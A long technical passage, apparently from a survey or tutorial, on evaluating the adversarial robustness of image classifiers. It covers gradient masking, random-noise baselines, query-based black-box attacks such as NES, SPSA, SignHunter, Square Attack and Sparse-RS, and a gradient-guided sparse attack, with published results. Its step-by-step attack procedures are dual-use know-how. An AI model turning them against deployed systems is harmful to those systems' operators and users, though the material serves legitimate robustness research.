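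A sharper curve resembles a spike more closely, so it describes the unit more accurately, but it brings back the vanishing gradient, and the problem compounds over many layers. For the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−β(x − 1))), the slope at x = 0.7 is about 0.75 when β is 5 and about 0.000015 when β is 50.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adapt the curve's sharpness during the attack and combine this with a version of PGD that works better with imprecise gradients. Their attack succeeded substantially more often than earlier ones across several types of spiking network and adversarial training, and they conclude that earlier studies had significantly overestimated robustness. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) had already improved on the standard curve by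 basing the derivative on how often a unit fires over time, and its attack also outperformed the usual attack.

Stronger attacks like these are the most convincing test because they find adversarial examples that the weaker ones missed. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks held up surprisingly well and attributed this to gradients with few non-zero entries. To rule out gradient masking, it used a weaker check, measuring the size of the gradients. But a large gradient can still be misleading, as it was on the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

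In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) used transfer to test for gradient masking in a spiking network that locates objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255, run directly on the network, cut its detection score from 0.528 to 0.042 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adversarial examples made on other detectors had little effect. When gradients are masked, transferred examples usually work better than direct attacks, so Kang and Baek conclude that the network's gradients were informative.

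The near-total collapse under PGD supports them more strongly than the failed transfer does, since transfer can fail just because two models differ. The attack's objective was to reduce the detector's total confidence, and by that measure Auto-PGD with 100 steps did better than the ten-step attack, removing 89% of detections compared with 29%. It left a slightly higher score, 0.056, which would look like a warning sign if lowering the score had been the objective. Kang and Baek observed this behaviour in only one of four spiking detectors, and they left the full AutoAttack suite and attacks that query the model for later work.

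## How far does random noise get on its own?

An attacker who adds random noise to an image doesn't use the gradient, so a zero or misleading gradient can't stop the attack. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the decision boundary, so the noise does little to move the image toward it.

### The cost of a random direction

Take a linear classifier with d input values. Let a be the margin and w its gradient. The shortest path to the boundary runs directly against w and has ℓ2 length r = a/‖w‖₂. A step at an angle θ to that path reaches the boundary at length

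t = r / cos θ

The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. For a random direction, each square has the same average, 1/d, so cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size. The noise must therefore be about √d times longer than the best perturbation to reach the boundary. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it.

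Shorter noise almost never works. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 55r crosses a flat boundary 16% of the time, but noise of length 10r does so about once in 70 million draws.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. If the attacker instead picks each pixel's sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel. The total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. The best perturbation is therefore stronger by a factor of

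‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

This ratio is √d if all the weights have the same size, about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image if the weights follow a bell curve, and 1 if only one pixel matters. In the earlier example with 3,072 equal-sized weights and a score of 0.5, the best perturbation at a budget of 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96, while random signs at the same budget typically change it by 0.017. To typically change the score by 0.5, random signs would need a budget of 0.90, which would destroy the image.

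Random noise is much more effective in low dimensions. For the two-pixel toy cat, 3.3% of perturbations drawn uniformly from within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 change the label.

### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d rule also holds for boundaries that curve gently enough. They measured curvature by the radius R of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point.

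A perturbation in a random direction travels about √d · r before it meets the boundary, where d is the input dimension and r is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. A sphere of radius R bends away from a flat plane by about s²/(2R) over a distance s, which here gives dr²/(2R). The theorem requires R to be at least 5dr times a further constant, which keeps the bend below a tenth of r. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, R must be more than 15,000 times r.

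The theorem also covers an attacker who chooses m random directions and finds the best combination of them. The perturbation needs to be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that works, so the factor is 10 when m is 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the average length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. They didn't report this ratio for a single random direction, where the curvature condition is hardest to satisfy.

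In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a gradient attack to find an adversarial example for each image, then drew 2,000 random perturbations with ℓ2 lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the adversarial perturbation. The table shows the share of vulnerable test images for which at least one draw changed the label. The first three rows give medians over two-class problems.

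| Dataset | Input values | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Noise was much weaker than the gradient attack, but the numbers don't match a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that noise drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses a flat boundary with probability at most

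½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2)

If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws of noise at ten times the adversarial distance would succeed on only about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, far below the measured 41%. The gradient attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were smaller by a factor of 1.6, a flat boundary would give about the measured share. On Fashion-MNIST, a flat boundary would let noise succeed on more than 99% of images, which is more than the measured share, so the boundary probably bends away from many images.

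### Noise at a stationary point

The √d rule assumes that the margin has a slope. At a stationary point, noise can do better because steps in opposite directions have the same second-order effect and don't cancel. If each pixel's noise is independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the loss changes on average by

½ σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This noise has a length of about σ√d. A step of the same length along the top eigenvector changes the loss by ½σ²dλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

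If all the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian are equal and positive, random noise raises the loss as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. If k of the d eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero, noise must be √(d/k) times longer than that step to raise the loss by the same amount on average. Within one linear region of a ReLU network for CIFAR-10, at most ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so noise must be at least 17.5 times longer.

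Negative eigenvalues reduce the average further. The earlier saddle, with margin 0.04 − x₁² + x₂², has zero trace, so noise leaves the loss unchanged on average. But about 16% of uniform draws from the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 change the label, namely those where x₁² exceeds x₂² by more than 0.04.

That share falls sharply when the margin curves upwards along more coordinates. Suppose the margin is 0.04 − x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …, with the same budget for every coordinate.

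| Coordinates along which the margin curves upwards | Share of uniform draws that change the label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.96% |
| 10 | about 1 in 160,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 560 billion |

Moving x₁ alone by 0.21 still changes the label in every row. Taking six signed gradient steps of 0.05 after a random start also works, even with 20 upward-curving coordinates.

### From noise errors to the nearest error

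Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse, estimating the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. Suppose each pixel's noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The part of the noise that points towards a flat boundary then also has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. If a share μ of noisy copies get the wrong label, the nearest error lies at distance

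r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, r is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original, so the nearest error is 24 times closer.

To test the formula on networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate on each image and compared it with the distance to the closest error PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Some of that deviation could come from PGD overestimating the distance.

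They also applied a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. For any classifier with error rate μ under this noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original image is that close to one.

Some theorists apply similar reasoning to natural images and conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that a key assumption of most of their theories is false for real images, because each class occupies an exponentially smaller part of the input space as resolution rises. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolution. The false assumption doesn't affect the theorem about noisy copies, because the researcher chooses the noise distribution.

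If noise errors and adversarial examples are linked, training that reduces one should also reduce the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Still correct with noise up to 0.03 | Still correct with noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
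|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training reduced both kinds of error, as the link predicts, and did better under noise than training on noise did. But that ranking depends partly on the scoring. If all test images are counted, the noise-trained network does better with noise up to 0.03, labeling about 93% correctly, compared with about 84% for the adversarially trained one.

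Training on noise gave no robustness to AutoAttack, which is consistent with the formula. For a flat boundary with normally distributed weights, an input must be about 1.3 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance to withstand an ℓ∞ change of 0.03. This distance is 19 standard deviations of the stronger noise in the table, so a network could make no errors in any practical number of noisy trials and still be far from robust.

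A linear model shows the same difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proves that, in a regression problem with Gaussian inputs, the extra error from random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, while the extra error from adversarial ones does not.

Ford and colleagues proposed using noise to check for gradient masking. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing and padding. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this test could have raised doubts about them earlier.

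A network that really is more robust can also fail the check. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's brightness thresholds probably explain its lower accuracy, because the noise pushes about 16% of black pixels past a brightness of 0.3.

### Noise compared with attacks that query the model

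In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) compared noise with black-box attacks that estimate the gradient of the margin by changing one pixel at a time and reading the model's outputs. The noise attack moved every pixel by the full budget in a random direction. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each network got wrong at a budget of 8/255.

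| Network | No attack | Random signs | One estimated-gradient step | Ten estimated-gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 7.6% | 19.4% | 86.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 5.6% | 17.1% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | 18.6% | 22.2% | 98.9% | 100% |

Noise therefore added between 4 and 12 percentage points to the existing error. The comparison favours the gradient attacks because the noise attack used only one draw per image, while the ten-step attack used 61,440 queries. Repeated draws would fool at least as many images as one draw, but Bhagoji and colleagues didn't measure how many.

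They tested another attack that needs no queries, which moves each pixel towards the average image of the nearest other class. It beat noise on one MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, causing 44.8% errors compared with 8.5%, but did worse than noise on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, with 9.3% errors.

On a ResNet-32 trained against FGSM, random noise caused more errors than a single gradient step. The network misclassified 7.9% of unaltered images and 10.9% of noisy ones. One estimated-gradient step produced an error rate of 8.5% using the margin and 2.4% using cross-entropy. The cross-entropy step seems to have corrected some of the network's existing mistakes. Ten steps using the margin raised the error rate to 100%, which confirms that the network was not robust.

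On an MNIST network trained against FGSM, noise worked much better as a starting point for a gradient step than as an attack on its own. Noise alone gave an error rate of 1.3%, and one gradient step alone gave 2.8%. Adding a little noise before the gradient step raised the error rate to 32.2%, with the same total budget of 0.3.

### What noise is good for

Noise is most useful inside a gradient attack, where it can help the attack leave a saddle point or average gradients. On its own it is mainly a baseline. If a gradient attack does worse than noise at the same budget, that is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. Beating noise is only a minimum requirement, because even a badly weakened gradient attack can do it in high dimensions.

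More draws add little to what the baseline can rule out. If n draws produce no errors, the true error rate under that noise is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, 2,000 draws without an error imply that the nearest adversarial example is at least 0.30 away in ℓ2 distance. A million draws would raise that distance only to 0.45. Larger noise can rule out errors further away with fewer draws, but the estimate depends on the boundary staying flat over a longer distance.

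## How does randomized search work without a gradient?

Random noise is a weak attack partly because each draw ignores the results of earlier ones. If a model returns scores as well as a label, an attacker can see whether a change lowered the margin even when the label stays the same, and can use that result to choose the next change.

Attackers use the scores in two ways. A gradient estimator compares the scores at several points around the current input, estimates a direction from the differences and takes a step along it, much as PGD does. Random search proposes a change and keeps it only if the score improves, without estimating a direction. Neither method needs backpropagation, so both work on models with no useful derivative. However, an estimated gradient can be as misleading as a computed one.

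### Estimating the gradient from scores

Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a single gradient then takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, avoided this cost by changing every pixel at once in random directions. For n directions v₁ to vₙ and a displacement σ, the estimated gradient of the margin m is

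(1/n) Σ_i v_i · [m(x + σv_i) − m(x − σv_i)] / (2σ)

The fraction is the slope along v_i, so a direction gets more weight if the margin changes quickly along it. One estimate takes 2n queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used, draws each entry of v_i from a bell curve. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used, sets each entry to 1 or −1 at random.

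Ilyas and colleagues combined NES with signed PGD steps and attacked Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, using 50 displaced images per step. The attack made the network output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimator against a model that reads text from images. As the paper stresses, the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of each estimate does. With n random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/d). For 25 pairs of displaced images and 268,203 pixel values, this is about 0.01, so each estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The attack still works because small gains add up over hundreds of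 steps.

### Why a wider displacement helps

Backpropagation computes the slope at a single point, while an estimator compares the model's scores at points separated by a distance the attacker chooses. If that distance is wider than a flat region, the scores differ and the estimate isn't zero.

Take the toy cat and the system that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, where displacements below 0.05 change nothing. A displacement of 0.06 gives these margins:

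| Direction | Margin after adding it | Margin after subtracting it | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.67 |
| (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 8.33 |

Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (3.33, −5), which points the same way as (2, −3), the gradient the margin would have without rounding. One of the four queries has a negative margin, so that query's input is an adversarial example.

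A gradient estimator loses this advantage if its displacement is very small. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so rounding the input to 8 bits would erase most of the displacement. The text reader that Sun and colleagues attacked rounds its input and then compresses it as a JPEG, and they point out that the displacement has to be large enough to survive both steps.

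Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against a defence that compresses ImageNet photographs as JPEGs. At a budget of 2/255, images made to fool the undefended network had reduced the defended network's accuracy to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. PGD had reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47%, while SPSA reduced it to 51% and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This suggests that little masking remained in that network, but the evidence is limited because, as with CURE, both attacks follow slopes. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the strength of NES varied between networks, probably because its estimates are unstable on networks that aren't smooth.

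### Estimating only the signs

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, tried to find those signs without estimating the gradient's magnitude. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with an initial guess at the sign for every pixel and moves each pixel by the maximum allowed amount in that direction. It then flips all the signs at once, then each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single pixels, undoing any flip that lowers the loss.

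Suppose the attack on the toy cat has a budget of 0.08 and first raises both pixels, which gives a margin of 0.22. It then tries lowering both, but the margin rises to 0.38, so it undoes that flip. On the third try it lowers only the first pixel, which brings the margin to −0.10 and changes the label.

SignHunter takes at most 8,192 queries to make a full pass over a CIFAR-10 image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that after a full pass it does at least as well as FGSM, provided the loss is close to linear over the distance it tests. It usually needs far fewer queries, because an attack can succeed with many signs wrong. In their tests, knowing the slope's sign for the 30% of pixel values where it was steepest was enough to fool the networks on roughly 70% of images.

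SignHunter never computes a slope. It makes large changes and keeps the ones that help, so it is already close to random search.

### Keeping only the changes that help

Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, repeatedly proposes a random change to the current point, measures the objective, and keeps the change only if the objective improves. Keeping only improvements is called greedy acceptance.

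The rule makes a large difference in high dimensions. For the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 equal-sized weights and a score of 0.5, a single draw of random signs would have to be 29 standard deviations from the average to succeed. An attacker can instead start from random signs, flip one randomly chosen sign at a time and keep the flip only if the score falls. About half the signs are wrong at the start, and each correction lowers the score by 0.0006, so the attack needs about 800 corrections, which take about 2,250 queries on average.

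### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, chose proposals that suit image classifiers. Their ℓ∞ attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by ε or −ε, with random signs.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose ε or −ε at random and apply that shift to the original pixels throughout the square, replacing the earlier shift. Clip any value that leaves the valid range.
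4. Query the model. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD shortens its steps. The first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 50 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 photograph. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves their area eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000, and ends with squares 3 pixels wide.

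The search shifts every pixel value by the full budget, except where clipping reduces the shift. These large shifts help on plateaus. In the earlier example, where four particular pixels all had to rise by more than 0.2, random shifts of 0.3 or −0.3 succeed on average once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 1,296 for a uniform random start. If the four pixels are neighbours, one square with a positive shift can raise them all.

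The square shape suits convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. A 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square at 16 positions, but inside a 3 × 12 rectangle of the same area at only 10.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. The attack needed an average of 401 queries using scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 using squares with independent signs, and 73 using squares with one sign per colour channel. Replacing the stripes with a uniform random start raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone caused misclassification on at least half the images.

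SignHunter needed 129 queries on average for the same ResNet-50, and Bandits, a gradient estimator that also uses information from earlier steps, needed 727. These tests used undefended networks and a perturbation budget about three times the 4/255 common for robust ImageNet models, so they measure query efficiency rather than how well the attacks work against gradient masking.

### Masked gradients that random search gets past

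The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a better test, because its brightness thresholds keep PGD from finding ℓ2 adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Each black-box attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Budget 2.0 | Budget 2.5 | Budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
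| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

SignHunter and Bandits don't use the network's gradient either, but that isn't enough to make them effective. SignHunter's ℓ2 version changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount, which is far too little to reach the thresholds, so it has almost no effect. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack instead picks two small windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed budget in the other, mostly near two central points. This probably works because it pushes a few pixels past the threshold.

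Square Attack doesn't always beat gradient attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked networks trained with logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 70.6% for one PGD run and 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 7.2%, which was better than one PGD run (27.0%) but worse than PGD with 100 restarts (1.7%).

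They also proved that a version of the search with independent signs converges to a stationary point if the objective is smooth and has no budget constraint. This guarantee is weak here, because gradient attacks also stall at stationary points. The evidence that random search gets past masking comes from experiments. Random search probably has an advantage because its proposals are large enough to jump over small flat regions and dips.

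### Sparse-RS

Under an ℓ0 budget the attacker may change k pixels to any colour. Gradient methods struggle with this because choosing pixels is a yes-or-no decision, and a full change of colour is often too large for the first-order approximation. Random search only has to propose allowed changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, do so as follows:

1. Pick k random pixels and set each colour channel of each one to 0 or 1 at random, which gives eight possible colours.
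2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels and give them random colours from the same eight.
3. Query the model and keep the swap only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the run goes on.

With k = 50, about 0.1% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph, Sparse-RS raised the error of a VGG-16 to 98.2% and that of a ResNet-50 to 95.8% within 10,000 queries. The best white-box attack that Croce and colleagues tested under the same rules, a version of PGD adapted to ℓ0 budgets, reached 87.0% on the VGG-16 and 81.2% on the ResNet-50.

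Sparse-RS also attacked ABS, an MNIST classifier that fits a generative model to each digit before making a prediction. Each prediction takes 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated from 1,000 starting points, so differentiating through it takes too much computation. An earlier black-box attack that changed up to 12 pixels produced 31% error, and Sparse-RS produced 55%.

Gradients worked better than random search for adversarial patches, where the changed pixels form a single square. With 20 × 20 patches on VGG-16, a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3% of images and random search on 87.8%. When the patch had to produce a chosen label, the white-box attack succeeded on 99.4% and random search on 72.7%, even though the patches were larger (40 × 40) and random search had 50,000 queries.

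### How well does the gradient predict a full pixel change?

Random search does not use the gradient, even where it would help. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Wu et al., 2019) combines the two. The attack starts from the gradient's direction, rotates it at random in some dimensions and keeps any rotation that lowers confidence in the true class. In one of the paper's examples, FGSM failed but a direction 36.1° away succeeded.

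*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines this combination for ℓ0 attacks. It treats every such attack as a way of proposing changes plus a rule for accepting them. Sparse-RS proposes random changes without using the gradient and accepts only those that improve the loss. Sparse PGD, the leading white-box attack for a fixed number of pixels, replaces each yes-or-no choice of pixel with a continuous number. It then takes gradient steps on these numbers and on the colours, and accepts every step.

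If λ limits how fast the margin's gradient changes as one pixel changes, the first-order prediction for a new colour can be wrong by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels. This error can be large because the change in colour is large. The study tested these predictions on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models. It stopped a search within its first 1,000 steps, tried changing each remaining pixel to the colour chosen using the gradient, and compared the predicted change in margin with the true one.

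| Models | Correlation between predicted and true change |
|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 model | −0.09 |
| Two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| Five ImageNet models | −0.21 to 0.04 |

On one robust ImageNet ResNet-50, changing each of the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted gain was predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.053.

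Other uses of the gradient were more reliable. It could often identify which of the already changed pixels contributed least, with correlations of 0.63–0.65 on the four robust ImageNet models. It also helped in choosing a colour. On the robust CIFAR-10 models, the colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight in 26–36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### Why greedy acceptance matters

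Suppose the gradient contains no information and the attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Changing any one of 50 helpful pixels lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once it has changed ten of them.

An attack that accepts every step is then just trying random sets of 20 pixels. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20, and the chance that a particular ten are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰. Multiplying these gives an upper bound on the success rate of about one in 7 × 10⁷ steps.

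With greedy acceptance the attacker can collect helpful pixels one at a time. If j of the changed pixels are already helpful, a random swap improves the set with probability

(20 − j)/20 · (50 − j)/1,004

The first factor is the chance of dropping an unhelpful pixel, and the second is the chance of adding a new helpful one. On average, the first helpful pixel takes about 20 attempts, the tenth takes about 45, and all ten together take about 300.

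This advantage depends on each helpful pixel lowering the margin on its own. In the study, the effects of adding one pixel and dropping another were nearly always additive, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports the assumption for single swaps, but is weaker evidence that it holds for ten pixels acting together.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* turns these measurements into an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. It starts from k random pixels with random colours, and each step works as follows:

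1. Compute the gradient at the current image and score every pixel by its predicted effect on the margin.
2. Draw unchanged pixels to add, with only a loose preference for high scores, and draw changed pixels to drop, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. Give each new pixel the colour that the signs of its gradient favour.
4. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls.
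5. After a rejected swap, don't propose the same pixels again until the attack has accepted another one.

The attack draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for drops. A pixel with z = 4 is therefore 2.7 times as likely as an average pixel to be added, but 55 times as likely to be dropped. With an infinite T, the attack would ignore the gradient, as Sparse-RS does.

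The next table shows the accuracy remaining after 10,000 steps of each attack. For sparse PGD, it shows the better of two versions. The last column is for sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with both versions of sparse PGD and counts an image as broken if any of the three fools the model. The attacker may change 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

| Model | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS | Combined |
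|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with sparse PGD | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
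| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained XCiT transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% | 28.4% |

Sparse-RS does far better than sparse PGD on the two models trained against sparse PGD. Like the networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, these models seem to have learned gradients that mislead the attack used in training. Sparse PGD does better on all four ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models and on both XCiT transformers. On ImageNet, Sparse-RS beats sparse PGD on four of five models when the attacks can change 20 pixels, but on none when they can change 100. This is likely because a random search needs more swaps to improve a larger set of pixels, while the number of queries stays the same.

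On 17 of the study's 18 main settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack and no more than one point weaker than the combination. The exception was the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 in the table. GRS was significantly stronger than the combination on eight settings.

### Ablation and cost

The study then removed parts of the attack one at a time. Accepting every swap had by far the largest effect.

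| CIFAR-10 model | GRS | Accepting every swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 5 pixels | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| TRADES with sparse PGD | 58.0% | 87.2% |

On ImageNet, the same change left accuracy 9.1 to 24.0 points higher. An earlier version of the attack did 0.9–2.5 points worse with random colours in place of the gradient's, and 0.5–1.3 points worse when it chose pixels uniformly. GRS did 4.0 points worse on the TRADES model when repeated proposals were allowed.

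Greedy acceptance clearly matters for GRS, but the ablation doesn't show that every attack needs it. Sparse PGD accepts every step, yet it reduced the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.4%, compared with 26.1% for GRS without greedy acceptance. Sparse PGD's proposals follow the gradient more consistently, so it depends less on rejecting bad ones.

In the study, a forward pass counts as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two. One step of GRS or sparse PGD takes three units and one query of Sparse-RS takes one, so the combined attack uses up to 7 units for every 3 that GRS uses. In the comparison at 10,000 steps, GRS therefore uses three times as much computation as Sparse-RS. The earlier version of GRS, given nearly the same computation as the combined attack, was significantly stronger on 8 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings and weaker on one.

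GRS took 138–166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the three combined attacks took 527–699 seconds. Part of that difference comes from the software, since the official Sparse-RS code took 277–423 seconds by itself even though it does the least computation per step.

It is unclear why the gradient helps GRS on the TRADES model. No measurement of single changes showed an advantage for using the gradient, yet the model's accuracy was 3.4 points lower under GRS than under Sparse-RS, and removing the gradient from GRS's proposals weakened the attack. GRS needs gradients to run, so it can't replace black-box attacks where the attacker has no access to them.

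### When the score is flat too

Greedy acceptance works only if the score changes. Suppose the attacker tries to lower the probability of the true class, which leads by a logit gap of 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to 1. A swap that narrows the gap from 20 to 19.9 is useful, but the score doesn't change, so the search rejects it. If an online service rounds probabilities to four decimal places, the score stays at 1 for any gap above 9.9.

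Reading the logits solves the problem. The margin falls from 20 to 19.9, so the search keeps the swap. Using the wrong class's probability also works if the model outputs it without rounding and it hasn't underflowed.

An attacker who sees only rounded scores needs to try changes large enough to cross the whole flat region in one step. The usual schedule in Square Attack and Sparse-RS makes this harder because it shrinks the changes as the queries run out, whether or not the search has made progress. If a run hasn't accepted any changes, restarting with large ones is likely to help more than extending it.

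The score can also stay constant because of which changes the search proposes. For the saddle with margin 0.04 − x₁² + x₂² and a budget of 0.3, moving both inputs by the full 0.3 gives a margin of 0.04 whatever the signs. A search that tests only these corners of the allowed region, as Square Attack does, would never change the label, although uniform random noise sometimes does. In a randomized model, the score changes even when the image doesn't. Unless the attacker averages several runs, the search can keep one lucky score as its best and then reject real improvements that don't beat it.

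Coarse scores cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues could read only the text their target model returned, so they scored each query by how similar that text was to the original transcription. Their pilot produced some severe failures, such as repeated or missing text, but the similarity did not fall to their target of 0.05 on any of the nine pages they completed.

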